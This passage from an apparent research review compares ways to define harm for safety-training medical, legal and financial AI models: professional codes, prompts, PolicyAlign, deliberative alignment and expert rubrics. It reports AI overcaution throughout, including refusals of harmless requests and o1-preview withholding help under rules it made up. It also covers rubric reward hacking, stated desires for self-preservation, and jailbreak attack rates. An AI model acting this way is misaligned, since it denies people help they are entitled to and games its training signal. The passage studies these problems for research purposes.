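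A third copy of each model was trained on both sets, 1,800 examples in all. This made the two Medalpaca models safer still, but Meditron-7B was about as safe with the medical set alone.

Neither the three models nor the versions of Llama they were built on had safety training to begin with. A specialist built on a safety-trained model might need less safety data than these models did, or might become overcautious sooner.

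### Training on 1,278 Chinese medical rules

In *A Human-Centric Pipeline for Aligning Large Language Models with Chinese Medical Ethics*, Jin, Ying and colleagues (2026) extracted 1,278 rules from 260 Chinese laws, clinical standards and ethical guidelines. These sources cover 12 risky areas of practice, such as organ transplantation and assisted reproduction. The set of rules is far longer than a list of nine principles or an ordinary constitution, but they used it as a constitution is normally used, to generate and judge training data. They call the resulting benchmark MedES.

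A language model wrote questions from the rules, imitating the way real users ask about their health. DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters, wrote several answers to each. Another model, which the researchers had trained on human judgements, accepted an answer only if it broke no rule, encouraged nothing unsafe, recognised the ethical issue, cited a law or guideline, gave practical advice and showed some empathy. The researchers used the accepted answers to train a version of DeepSeek-R1 with 7 billion parameters. They repeated the process for five rounds, each time adding questions in the areas where the small model had done worst.

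The six people who supplied the human judgements may not have been experts in the usual sense. Jin and colleagues call them expert annotators in the main text, but describe them in the ethics statement as undergraduates aged 18 to 20 with foundational training in medicine and ethics.

The checking model would reject a bare refusal, because a refusal gives no practical advice. The small model therefore learned from useful answers, whereas the AMA data contained only refusals. On open questions about ethical cases, the share of the small model's answers that broke a rule or gave unsafe advice fell from 16.2% to 3.2%.

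Jin and colleagues found that professional accuracy rose. Their drug safety questions come from a Chinese pharmacists' exam and their emergency questions from MedQA.

| Questions | 7B model before training | After five rounds | 671B model that wrote the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical and legal rules | 26.8% | 43.1% | 60.2% |
| Drug safety | 34.7% | 52.8% | 88.4% |
| Emergency care | 41.0% | 61.6% | 89.1% |

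Chance cannot explain gains of 18 points on 3,896 drug questions and 21 points on 1,377 emergency questions. But the harm definition might not explain them either, because no copy of the model was trained on generic refusals for comparison. The small model was also trained to imitate answers from a much larger model that had far more medical knowledge, and it probably picked up some of that knowledge. It had plenty of room to improve, since Qwen2.5-7B, a general model of the same size, scored 73.0% on the drug questions and 82.0% on the emergency questions without any of this training.

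Part of the gain could come from learning the exam's answer format. HuatuoGPT-o1-7B, a medical model, scored only 3.6% on the questions about ethical and legal rules and 15.0% on emergency care. Scores that low suggest that many of its answers failed because of their format. If the small DeepSeek model had the same problem before training, any training on well-formatted answers would have raised its score. The results do show that accuracy can rise when a model is trained on professional rules, whereas training on a set of refusals would not be expected to raise it.

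### Professional codes as instructions

A developer can also put a professional code in the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation begins, instead of training the model on it. This leaves the model's parameters unchanged, so the model cannot lose knowledge, but it may still refuse more requests or answer differently.

*MedConstBench* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared four such prompts on ten open models. One contained the AMA principles, one the World Health Organization's guidance on AI for health, and one a plain instruction to do no harm. The fourth had no ethical content. The models answered 400 clinical dilemmas and 400 questions about medical ethics. The other nine models scored each answer 0, 1 or 2 on twelve criteria, three for each of four classic principles: respect for the patient's autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good, and justice.

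On the dilemmas, the average score was 1.66 with no constitution, 1.72 with the AMA principles, 1.73 with the WHO guidance and 1.65 with "do no harm". Nine of the ten models scored higher with the AMA principles than with "do no harm". The "do no harm" instruction seems to have made models more protective at the patient's expense, since scores for respecting autonomy fell in eight of the ten. These results modestly support the idea that a profession's own standards balance duties better than a general warning about harm.

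But the differences are small on a scale of 0 to 2, and on the questions about medical ethics the AMA prompt scored only about 0.03 higher than the plain one. The criteria also favour some prompts. The WHO guidance stresses autonomy and fair access to care, and half of the criteria reward attention to autonomy and justice, so a model could gain points by repeating what its prompt told it to consider.

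The same document can also raise one model's score and lower another's. The WHO guidance improved nine of the ten models on the dilemmas, but Llama-3-8B's score fell from 1.57 to 1.25. With the AMA principles, that model's score rose to 1.67. Yang and colleagues therefore recommend testing each constitution on the model that will use it. They found that 30 dilemmas were usually enough to choose the best constitution.

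They did not measure professional accuracy. None of the twelve criteria covers whether the medical facts in an answer are right, and the models did not take an exam. An answer could discuss consent and fairness thoughtfully but give the wrong toxic dose of paracetamol. The models also received no safety training, so the results cannot show how much skill a model loses from it.

Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning*, trained models to make better use of whatever principles their prompt contains. The model drafts an answer, criticises the draft against the principles and revises it. The training used 125 general principles that people had proposed for AI, such as being friendly, but no professional codes. They then tested the models on medical and financial requests and principles from the benchmark by Hui and colleagues.

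One comparison used two copies of the 7-billion-parameter model Olmo-3, one trained with the new method and the other with standard Constitutional AI. Both had the same professional principles in their prompts. A judge model chose the answer that fitted those principles better, and the new method had a win rate of 72.4% on medical requests and 59.0% on financial ones. The advantage must therefore come from the training method, and a model can apparently get better at applying a professional code without training on it.

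The method also changed how the models refused. Across all five models and all tests, the number of refusals fell only slightly, from 3,224 with an ordinary prompt to 3,179 with the method, but the share of refusals that offered an alternative rose from 66.4% to 91.1%. Counting refusals alone would not show this improvement, while scoring open answers with a rubric might count it as a gain in skill. The comparisons by Bell and colleagues measure how well an answer fits the principles, not whether its medical or financial content is correct.

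### Specific against general principles

A professional constitution may work better than generic rules because it comes from a profession, or just because its rules are more specific. In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic (2023) tested specificity without involving a profession. They wanted to discourage five traits in AI systems, including stated desires for power and self-preservation.

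The researchers began with questions about these traits, each with two possible answers. A language model chose the better answer in every pair, once using principles aimed at the particular traits and once using principles based only on what was best for humanity. The researchers then trained a preference model on each set of choices. A preference model scores answers and can later guide reinforcement learning. Because the questions and answers were identical, any difference between the two preference models had to come from the constitution.

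The specific constitution did slightly better at discouraging the traits it named, but the general one did better on ordinary harms, such as toxic or illegal advice. A constitution written for one purpose may have weaknesses outside it. In the experiment by Han and colleagues, the medical data did better even on general harms, which is the opposite of what this result would lead us to expect. That is another reason to suspect that the advantage came more from GPT-4's better refusals than from the AMA's principles.

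The general constitution seemed to discourage the traits effectively only in the largest preference model, which had 175 billion parameters. A small model may not be able to work out what "best for humanity" implies in a particular case. The specialist models in these experiments are far smaller, so they might also need explicit rules. However, the specific constitution also worked much better at 175 billion parameters than at 52 billion, and a small model from 2026 is far more capable than one of the same size from 2023.

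The AMA principles were written for physicians, but they are too general to settle when a model should tell an anonymous user what dose of paracetamol is toxic. A hospital could write a specific rule for this without citing any code of ethics.

Kundu and colleagues also found a loss of helpfulness when they used reinforcement learning to train a model on the "best for humanity" preferences alone. The model became evasive and steadily less helpful, recommending human experts in reply to questions it could have discussed. They trained a second model on the same preferences plus 97,706 human comparisons of which answer was more helpful. That model stayed about as helpful as one trained with ordinary Constitutional AI, and was nearly as harmless. Adding data about good answers thus protected helpfulness without changing the constitution's definition of harm, which supports the rival explanation.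 The study measured crowdworkers' preferences in conversation, though, not accuracy in a profession.

Whether a principle is phrased as a prohibition or a duty may also matter. *C3AI* (2025) reduced Anthropic's 58 principles to 15 for training, and found that the trained models followed prohibitions better than positive duties. In Anichkov and colleagues' test of professional codes, the weaker models respected prohibitions twice as often as obligations. The AMA principles are mostly obligations. Rewriting them as prohibitions may improve compliance, but would also remove the duties to inform and to treat that give a model reasons to answer.

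Lyu and colleagues compared specific and general principles in a setting closer to professional work, a mental-health chatbot. They ran the same training process once with four vague principles and once with four specific ones, and kept an untrained version for reference. They took the specific principles from guidelines on using language models in mental health, so this design also varies two things at once: how specific the rules are and where they come from.

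### Law and finance

Researchers have turned legal and financial codes into tests of models, but these tests do not compare training sets. Bell and colleagues had trouble validating their judge model in law, so they left out the legal requests from Hui and colleagues. Anyone who trains a legal model on a professional code would face the same problem when measuring whether the model had become safer.

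There is a good argument that medicine, law, finance and national security need different constitutions, because the same value can require different conduct in each. *CONTEXTADAPT* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2026) compares their rules on honesty, autonomy and confidentiality. Medical guidance lets a doctor withhold information if disclosing it would seriously harm the patient. A lawyer's duty of honesty applies first to the court, even when the truth hurts the client. A general instruction to be honest leaves out both the doctor's exception and the lawyer's duty to put the court first.

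General models already seem to account for most of these differences. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi gave 12 models 107 scenarios and asked what the professional should do. On average, the recommended action matched the professional standard 95.9% of the time, with averages for law and finance ranging from 94.3% to 99.4% depending on the value. The models gave the relevant professional rule as their reason in only 46.1% of answers. If models usually reach the right decision without citing the code, training them on it can improve their decisions only slightly in cases like these.

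Anichkov and colleagues got a very different result when they asked models to do the work themselves. A typical request was for a document that a professional might need, such as a notary's clause or a justification for choosing a supplier, where the text would breach the profession's code. Of 14 combinations of model and reasoning mode, 11 produced the improper text for most such requests, usually without a warning. The two studies used different models, languages and codes, so the gap has several possible causes. One plausible cause is that models check for ethical problems when asked for a decision but not when asked for a draft. Training on a professional code could teach them to notice these problems in routine work. That would make a legal or financial model safer by its profession's standards, but it would not by itself raise the model's score on a law or finance exam.

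## Refusal policies from experts and professional rules

Developers who want to train a model on a professional code usually have to turn it into example answers first. In PolicyAlign, Wu and colleagues instead put the text of the code in the prompt of the copy of the model that acts as the teacher. They tried this with medical, legal and financial policies and tested the models on exams in each field, but did not compare a professional policy with a general one.

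### How PolicyAlign trains a policy into a model

The first step is to give the policy to a strong language model, such as GPT-5.4, and ask it to write requests that would violate the policy. The requests should cover many kinds of violation and vary in severity and wording. No human labels the requests or writes example answers to them.

The second step discards requests that would teach the model little. For each request *x*, the copy with the policy in its prompt (the teacher) writes an answer *y*ᴛ, and the copy without it (the student) writes an answer *y*ₛ. The researchers then calculate a score:

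*s*(*x*) = ℓ(*y*ₛ | *x*) − ℓ(*y*ᴛ | *x*)

Here ℓ is the average log-probability per token that the student gives to an answer. If ℓ is −0.4 for the student's own answer and −2.1 for the teacher's, the score is 1.7, which means the policy changes the answer a great deal. If ℓ is −0.5 for the teacher's answer instead, the score is only 0.1, because the model already behaves much as it would with the policy. The researchers keep the requests with the highest scores.

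The score measures how improbable the teacher's answer is, not how much safer it is, so an answer in an unusual style could also score highly. The filter still helped: with the same training budget, the general model Qwen2.5-7B resisted 87.6% of the disguised harmful requests in the WildJailbreak test when trained on filtered requests, compared with 74.1% when trained on randomly chosen ones.

In the third step, the student answers the remaining requests. At each token of its answer *ŷ*, the training compares the student's probabilities for the next token with the teacher's, and lowers this loss:

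*L*(θ) = E [ Σₜ D( π_θ(· | *x*, *ŷ*₍<ₜ₎) ‖ π_ref(· | *x*, *C*, *ŷ*₍<ₜ₎) ) ]

π_θ is the student, π_ref is the teacher, *C* is the policy, *ŷ*₍<ₜ₎ is the answer so far, and E is the average over requests and answers. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another: D(*p* ‖ *q*) = Σ *p* log(*p*/*q*), summed over the possible next tokens.

At some point in its answer to the paracetamol question, the student might give a 90% probability to a word starting a toxic dose and 10% to one starting advice to call an ambulance. If the policy moves the teacher to 20% and 80%, the divergence is about 1.15, and training pushes the student toward the advice. If the teacher is at 88% and 12%, the divergence is about 0.002, and training changes almost nothing.

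This is the reverse form of the divergence, because the student's probabilities weight the sum. The penalty is largest where the student assigns high probability to words that the teacher rates as very unlikely. The forward form would weight the sum by the teacher's probabilities, which would train the student to assign some probability to everything the teacher might generate.

The teacher starts as an identical copy of the student, and after each step its parameters move 1% of the way toward the student's. It therefore has no medical knowledge that the student lacks, unlike the much larger model that wrote the training answers in the Chinese medical ethics project.

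The drawback is that the harm definition the student learns is really a 7-billion-parameter model's interpretation of the policy.

### Medical, legal and financial policies

Wu and colleagues used the AMA principles for medicine, the American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct for law, and the CFA Institute's code of ethics and standards for finance. They lightly rewrote each document as instructions for a model and trained Qwen2.5-7B on each for 100 steps. Qwen2.5-7B is a general model, so the exams measure its general professional knowledge, not skill it gained from specialisation.

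All three models became safer. GPT-4o rated their replies to harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5. After PolicyAlign, the average fell from 1.753 to 1.100 on MedSafetyBench. On GuardSet-X, a set of harmful and harmless requests from several fields, it fell from 3.942 to 2.083 in law and from 4.294 to 2.212 in finance. The legal and financial models still fully answered 98.5% and 99.32% of the harmless requests.

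PolicyAlign cost the model only 21 right answers on MedQA, compared with the 165 it lost through supervised fine-tuning on the same medical policy.

The MedQA score after supervised fine-tuning, 45.95%, is probably real, though it could be a copying error because it is identical to the model's MMLU-Pro score after supervised fine-tuning on a general policy. The score corresponds to a whole number of right answers out of 1,273, which is true of only about one in eight percentages with two decimal places.

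The FinanceBench result is much weaker evidence, because the drop after supervised fine-tuning is almost certainly only ten answers. The full benchmark has 10,231 questions, but the public release has 150, according to *Bad Genius* (2026), which tests other AI systems on FinanceBench. The published percentages exactly fit a test of 150 questions.

Both methods used the same policy, so its content alone cannot explain the gap on MedQA. PolicyAlign's model also had the best safety scores, so it did not keep those answers by being less safe. The training method mattered a great deal, as it did with the general policy.

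The two methods differ in several ways, any of which could have protected the exam score. In supervised fine-tuning, the strong model that wrote the requests also wrote the answers. The PolicyAlign student learned from its own answers, which keeps training close to what the model already does. PolicyAlign also filtered its requests.

### The missing comparison with a general policy

To show that the professional definition preserved the model's skill, the researchers would need to train another copy of Qwen2.5-7B on a general policy, with the same method and number of steps, and give it the same professional exams. They did not include such a model in their comparisons, which covered the original model, the model with the policy in its prompt, supervised fine-tuning on the policy, and three kinds of reinforcement learning.

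Wu and colleagues trained the model on a general policy in a separate experiment, using a document on the risks of generative AI from NIST, the US standards agency. They trained it for 50 steps instead of 100 and used MMLU-Pro as the exam.

| Policy and exam | Loss after supervised fine-tuning | Loss after PolicyAlign |
|---|---|---|
| General policy, MMLU-Pro | 5.75 points | 0.45 points |
| Medical policy, MedQA | 12.97 points | 1.65 points |

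The loss was larger under the professional policy with both methods. The exams and the amount of training differ too much to attribute this to the AMA principles, but nothing in the figures suggests that professional rules reduce the loss.

The missing model would take only about ten hours to train on a single processor at this size. On-policy training also does not require a professional document. *EOPSA* (2026) uses a similar method in which the teacher receives only a short generic hint. The teacher is instructed to refuse harmful requests with no partial compliance and to answer harmless ones fully without safety disclaimers. Neither hint allows the limited answer that a toxicologist might want for the paracetamol question. Training one copy of a model with such hints and another with a toxicologist's policy would test whether that difference matters.

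### Putting the policy only in the prompt

Wu and colleagues also tested their general policy as a prompt alone, which cannot erase what the model knows. In the table, "unsafe answers" is the average over four tests. "Safe requests answered" comes from XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process (a running computer program). MATH500 has 500 math problems.

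| Model | Unsafe answers | Safe requests answered | MMLU-Pro | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 31.52% | 94.4% | 51.70% | 53.4% |
| Policy in prompt | 19.29% | 85.2% | 51.61% | 54.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 8.03% | 81.6% | 45.95% | 40.4% |
| PolicyAlign | 6.95% | 88.8% | 51.25% | 54.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, original | 29.08% | 94.8% | 66.29% | 72.8% |
| Policy in prompt | 11.42% | 71.2% | 68.41% | 74.0% |
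| Supervised fine-tuning | 7.28% | 67.2% | 65.88% | 70.8% |
| PolicyAlign | 5.61% | 87.6% | 68.29% | 74.8% |

Adding the policy to the prompt reduced the share of safe requests that Qwen2.5-7B fully answered by 9.2 points but barely changed its MMLU-Pro score. For Qwen3-4B, the share fell by 23.6 points and the exam score rose slightly. A model can become much more reluctant to answer suspicious-sounding questions without lowering its score on a general exam, presumably because few exam questions sound suspicious. Medical exam scores may be affected more, given how many basic-science questions Claude Fable 5 refused.

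Qwen2.5-7B solved 65 fewer mathematics problems after supervised fine-tuning, which suggests a different kind of damage. Refusals are an unlikely explanation because mathematics problems rarely resemble harmful requests. The model may have lost some reasoning ability, or it may have learned to write shorter answers that skip the working. Changing which requests count as harmful would not fix either problem.

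Qwen3-4B shows the opposite pattern. Supervised fine-tuning on the same policy lowered its score by less than half a point on MMLU-Pro but by 27.6 points on the safe requests. A better definition of harm could recover much more lost performance in this model than in Qwen2.5-7B, though most of the gain would not appear in an exam score.

One of the reinforcement learning methods trained Qwen2.5-7B on its own answers, scored by a reward model that was given the policy. The trained model kept nearly all of its MMLU-Pro score, at 50.69%, but answered only 82.0% of the safe requests, about the same as after supervised fine-tuning. Learning from its own answers seems to have protected the model's knowledge but not its willingness to help.

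PolicyAlign did better than the prompt on safe requests, even though the student learned from a teacher that was a copy of itself with the same prompt. This is probably because the training requests were all meant to violate the policy, so the student learned how the teacher handled harmful requests but had little chance to learn its excessive caution about harmless ones. Leaving legitimate questions out of the training set may have helped prevent over-refusal, although it looks like a poor way to do so.

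### Detailed rules and worked cases

A longer policy in the prompt can make a model both less safe and less helpful. In *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*, Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave three open models detailed general safety rules covering twelve kinds of harm and told them to reason through the relevant rules before answering. They also tried a much simpler instruction to reflect on social norms and the law, with a few example cases.

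One attack disguises harmful requests with persuasive falsehoods. The detailed rules raised its success rate on Llama-3-8B from 19.4% to 62.3%, but lowered it from 48.7% to 26.9% on Deepthought-8B, a model built to reason before answering. All three models became less helpful on XSTest. The researchers suggest that detailed rules make a model fixate on alarming words, such as "eliminate" in a question about eliminating jobs at a company.

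Every model was safer when prompted with the simple instruction and cases than with the detailed rules, both with and without attacks. The researchers also trained models on three sets of answers to 500 harmful requests: curt refusals, reasoning from the detailed rules, and reasoning from the simple instruction with cases. Models trained on reasoning from the instruction with cases were safer and more helpful than those trained on reasoning from the detailed rules. Training on curt refusals gave the best protection in most tests but made models much less helpful on safe requests.

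Jin, Wu and colleagues also trained Llama-3-8B using reinforcement learning with the cases. The model then answered 89.1% of the safe XSTest requests, up from 88.0% originally, and its MMLU score was almost unchanged at 34.1%. They report exam scores only for models trained with cases, so the results do not show whether detailed rules would have lowered those scores.

The policies in this study were general, but the finding suggests that experts could also contribute worked cases. A toxicologist could write a handful, such as the paracetamol question asked by a nurse on a hospital system and the same question asked by a distressed stranger. These might teach a model more than a professional code that mentions neither. The profession's advantage would then be its judgement of particular cases, which a team without clinicians would find hard to imitate.

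### Deliberative alignment

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how the company trained safety policies into much larger models, its o-series, by teaching them to recall the relevant rules and reason about them before answering. OpenAI first trains a model to be helpful, without any safety data. It then puts the relevant policy in the prompt, collects the model's reasoning and answers, and removes the policy from the prompt. A second model, given the policy, filters the results, and the first model trains on those that remain. In a final stage of reinforcement learning, a reward model that is also given the policy scores new answers.

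OpenAI found that its o1 model refused more harmful requests and answered more harmless ones than earlier models. The o1 system card (OpenAI, 2024) reports that the share of safe answers on its harder set of harmful requests rose from 71.3% for GPT-4o to 92% for o1, and the share of harmless XSTest requests answered rose from 92.4% to 94%. But o1 reasons at length before answering and GPT-4o does not, so the reasoning may have contributed as much to these gains as the policy did. The system card does not compare o1's exam scores with those of a copy that had different safety training.

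The system card also describes over-refusals based on policies the model made up. OpenAI used a monitor to check the reasoning behind 102,443 answers from o1-preview, an early version of the model. The monitor flagged 91 answers (0.09%) in which the model withheld information because of such a policy. In an example from o1, the model refused to help a user with a study plan for a university in China because it had concluded that this would be a form of cheating. The rate is low and the prompts were synthetic, but a model that has learned to look for rules can apply one that nobody wrote, and improving the written policy would not necessarily prevent this.

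OpenAI's tests for disallowed content give more direct support to the case for professional input. They covered advice in regulated fields such as medicine and law, along with hateful content and criminal advice. A general-purpose chatbot might reasonably be cautious about giving medical or legal advice, but a medical or legal model exists largely to give it. A developer who re-aligned a specialist model on rules like these could train it to refuse the questions it was built to answer.

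Smaller open models can lose much of their general skill when they are trained on another model's reasoning about a policy. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, had several reasoning models answer the same pool of requests using the same kind of safety policies, then trained six smaller open models on the answers. The largest of the six, Qwen2.5-14B, lost between 48% and 57% of its score on general tests when a model with 1.5 billion parameters had written the answers. The losses were smaller when larger models had written the answers.

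The choice of model to write the training answers thus had a large effect on skill, whatever the policy contained. If a hospital wrote an excellent policy but had a small medical model write the answers because that model knew the field, the trained model could lose more skill than it would with a general policy and answers from a stronger model.

### Safe completions

For GPT-5, OpenAI changed what the training rewards. Earlier models learned to classify a request and then either comply or refuse. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, instead score each answer for helpfulness *h* and for safety *s*, both between 0 and 1, and use the product as the reward:

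*r* = *h* × *s*

Suppose an anonymous user asks the paracetamol question, and the policy treats an exact threshold as risky. A complete answer might score 1.0 for helpfulness but 0.2 for safety, for a reward of 0.2. A bare refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1.0 for safety, for a reward of 0.1. An answer that explains the urgency and how to get help, but leaves out the threshold, might score 0.7 and 1.0, for the highest reward of 0.7. On a hospital system whose policy allows the threshold, the complete answer would also score 1.0 for safety, for a reward of 1.0. Because the policy affects the reward through *s*, a badly written policy would still lead the model to the wrong answer.

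OpenAI also rewrote the part of the policy on wrongdoing. The old rules required a model to refuse any request that came too close to asking for advice or instructions. Under the new rules, an answer is unsafe if it would make a harmful act materially easier, so general information about a risky subject is acceptable unless the user has stated an intention to do harm.

Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini, one with refusal training and one with safe completions. The architecture, the amount of safety training and the rest of the data were the same. Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, compared the two on 2,000 real ChatGPT prompts about illicit behaviour. They judged 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, against 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and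 the refusal-trained model's answer more helpful in 30%, and rated the rest as ties.

This comparison is better controlled than most comparisons of safety training, and it shows that a model can become more helpful without becoming less safe with the same amount of safety training. It does not isolate the effect of the harm definition, because the reward and the policy changed together.

Much of the gain also came from better refusals. An automated grader rated helpfulness from 1 to 4, giving 1 for a bare refusal and up to 3 for concrete alternatives. The safe-completion model's score rose by more than one point on malicious prompts but only slightly on harmless and ambiguous ones, which include most of what a professional would ask.

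On 620 prompts about dangerous biology, some of them harmless questions that sounded risky, the safe-completion model was as safe as the other and scored about half a point higher for helpfulness. This is the most relevant result for specialist work, but the ratings don't show whether the model's knowledge of biology changed.

### Who wrote the policies

None of these experiments compares a model trained on a policy written by experts with a copy trained on a policy written by laypeople. OpenAI used its own policies, and Jin, Wu and colleagues adapted their detailed rules from OpenAI's published ones. Wu and colleagues started from documents by professional bodies, but the researchers, most of them at Alibaba, turned these into instructions for a model.

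The professional bodies wrote their rules for human practitioners. The ABA rules cover reasonable fees and duties to former clients, and the CFA standards cover record-keeping and the proper use of the institute's own titles. A lawyer asked to write a refusal policy for a legal model would leave most of this out and add rules on matters the code does not address, such as when to explain a defence to someone who may be planning a crime. The ABA also restricts the unauthorised practice of law. A model that took this rule literally could refuse to give any legal advice because it has no licence, but PolicyAlign's model answered a high share of harmless legal requests, which suggests that this did not happen.

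Hui and colleagues gave experts a more direct role when they built TRIDENT from the same three codes. Specialists in each field identified the concrete duties and limits in each principle. Three of them then reviewed every harmful prompt, which stayed in the benchmark only if all three agreed that it broke a principle. Developers could use the same procedure to write a refusal policy.

However, they would need to drop the unanimity requirement. Experts rejected the most prompts in medicine and law, where borderline cases made harm harder to judge. Laypeople can usually recognise a flagrant violation too, so an expert's policy is most likely to differ from theirs on borderline cases, which the unanimity requirement removes.

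## Rubrics written by domain experts

Experts who write a refusal policy have to agree on which requests a model may answer. Experts who write a rubric can largely avoid that decision because a rubric scores the model's answers. A rubric therefore seems better suited than a constitution or a refusal policy to protecting a model's skills. But it is also harder to evaluate as a definition of harm, because a model trained on a medical rubric, for example, learns medicine along with safety.

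### From criteria to a training signal

An invented rubric for the paracetamol question might look like this:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Gives the correct toxic threshold for a 50 kg adult | +5 |
| States how soon treatment must start | +5 |
| Sends anyone who may have taken too much to emergency care at once | +10 |
| Gives a toxic threshold that is too high | −10 |
| Says it is safe to wait for symptoms | −10 |

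A language model acting as judge decides which criteria describe the answer. HealthBench adds up the points for those criteria and divides by the total positive points, which is 20 here. For training, *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* also gives credit for every fault the answer avoids and divides by the total of all the points, which is 40 here.

| Answer | HealthBench formula | Formula with credit for avoided faults |
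|---|---|---|
| Correct and complete | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Deadline and emergency advice, no threshold | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| Deadline and emergency advice, threshold too high | 0.25 | 0.63 |
| Bare refusal | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Deadline, threshold too high, advice to wait for symptoms | −0.75 | 0.13 |

The refusal scores zero under the HealthBench formula, and the most dangerous answer scores below zero. The other formula gives the refusal half marks for avoiding mistakes that only an actual answer could contain.

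Most of the studies below train on these scores with the same kind of reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a question, and training makes the above-average ones more likely and the below-average ones less likely. The five answers in the table average 0.25 under the HealthBench formula, so training would favour the first two and discourage the refusal and the most dangerous answer. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had the model write 16 answers to each question and used GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Developers can also use the scores to pair better answers with worse ones, and train the model to prefer the better answer in each pair.

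The method compares answers with one another, so training discourages a refusal only if the model can already write something better. If a weak model's other answers all scored −0.75, the refusal would be the best of the group and training would reinforce it.

Small choices in the formula also matter. Gunjal and colleagues word their negative criteria positively, as in "The response avoids misinformation", which an empty refusal also satisfies. The standard reward in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) raises negative scores to zero, so the refusal and the most dangerous answer in the table would earn the same reward. A toxicologist could write an excellent rubric and still end up with a model that refuses too much, or one whose training didn't favor refusing over giving lethal advice.

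### HealthBench's criteria

According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), OpenAI developed HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations, with 262 physicians across 60 countries. The physicians wrote about 48,000 criteria, most of which apply to only one conversation each. The conversations fall under seven themes, including emergency referrals, asking for missing context and responding under uncertainty. A separate set of consensus criteria covers recurring decisions, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly.

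*Reward Hacking* used a language model to sort HealthBench's criteria by what they measure. About 49% of the weight goes to stating particular medical content. Safety disclaimers, such as advice to see a professional, account for 19%, avoiding specific faults for 15%, and factual correctness for 8%. Most of the rest concerns style. A model trained on these criteria therefore gets much of its reward for supplying medical content and only a minority for anything resembling a harm definition.

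### Expert and generic rubrics under the same training

Gunjal and colleagues come closest to comparing professional and generic rubrics under one training method. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 20,000 medical questions, each with its own rubric, which GPT-4o wrote from a reference answer. They trained another copy with one fixed list for every question, with criteria such as being concise and containing correct information. This copy did worse on HealthBench.

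This supports specific criteria over vague ones, but it is weak evidence about harm definitions. The fixed list contained general criteria for good answers, not generic safety rules. The researchers also started from the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, which had no specialist skill for safety training to damage.

In a second experiment, they trained copies of the model on 3,500 HealthBench questions and tested them on 1,000 others. This time they could use the physicians' own criteria.

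| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitation of expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's overall rating, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubrics, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Physician-written rubrics | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubrics, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

The physicians' rubrics did no better than those a model wrote from a reference answer, even though physicians had also written the test criteria. The gap of 1.1 points is too small to show that the model's rubrics were better. Expert knowledge still seems to help, since rubrics written without a reference answer did worse, but an expert apparently doesn't need to write the criteria if the model has a good answer to work from. Imitating expert answers gave the lowest score, so expert content did not make up for a poor training method.

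Criteria can also be specific to medicine but apply to many questions. In *Health-SCORE*, Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues (2026) merged HealthBench criteria that expressed the same idea into 29 reusable ones, such as staying faithful to the laboratory results in a patient's record. A language model picks the criteria that apply to each question. Models trained on the selected criteria performed about as well as models trained on the physicians' question-specific criteria. The fixed list in the study by Gunjal and colleagues may therefore have failed because it was vague, rather than because it was the same for every question.

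*Rubricon* (2026) is more tightly controlled than most of this work because it trains Qwen3.5-9B with one recipe and changes only the program that generates the rubrics. One generator's rubrics led to higher scores on HealthBench's expert criteria at every checkpoint, so a rubric's content affects the results when the training stays the same. But both generators were automatic, and neither produced generic safety rules.

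Claims that automatic rubrics match expert ones need some care. *Baichuan-M2* (2025) reports 92.7% agreement between its rubric generator and clinical experts on 100 cases, but it counted two criteria as consistent if they had the same general purpose. Two criteria about dosage could therefore count as consistent and still set different limits.

### ProMedical's safety veto

When a rubric adds up points, good content can offset a dangerous mistake. In the paracetamol example, an answer that sets the toxic threshold too high still scores 0.25 because its emergency advice outweighs the error. Geng, Huang and colleagues (2026) designed the rubrics in *ProMedical* to prevent this.

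Their rubrics have three parts. Proficiency criteria cover accuracy and completeness, and their weights add up to 1. Excellence criteria give a bonus for qualities such as empathy. Safety criteria work as a veto. The reward for an answer is

*r* = clip(*S*₁ + *αS*₂, 0, 1 + *β*) − *λS*₃

*S*₁ is the proficiency score, *S*₂ the number of excellence criteria met and *S*₃ the number of safety violations. The clip keeps the first part between 0 and 1 + *β*, where *β* leaves room for the bonus. The penalty *λ* is at least 1 + *β*, so a single violation cancels even the highest possible score.

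Suppose *β* is 0.2 and *λ* is 1.2, and the three positive paracetamol criteria serve as the proficiency score. An answer with good emergency advice but too high a threshold now gets 0.75 − 1.2 = −0.45. A bare refusal gets 0, unless it breaks a safety criterion by leaving out the emergency advice.

The veto also means a model must be more confident in the threshold before stating it raises the expected score. Leaving it out always scores 0.75 under either scheme. Under the HealthBench formula, stating it scores higher on average if the model has at least a 67% chance of being right. With the veto, that chance has to be about 83%. The stricter requirement is reasonable for an overdose, but a nurse would get the exact figure less often from a model that is unsure of it.

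Gemini 3 Pro drafted the rubrics. Medical professionals corrected a sample of 500 in each round, and the corrected rubrics served as examples for the next. In the end, 96.4% of the rubrics passed expert review. Geng and colleagues used them to train a reward model, which they then used to train Qwen3-8B.

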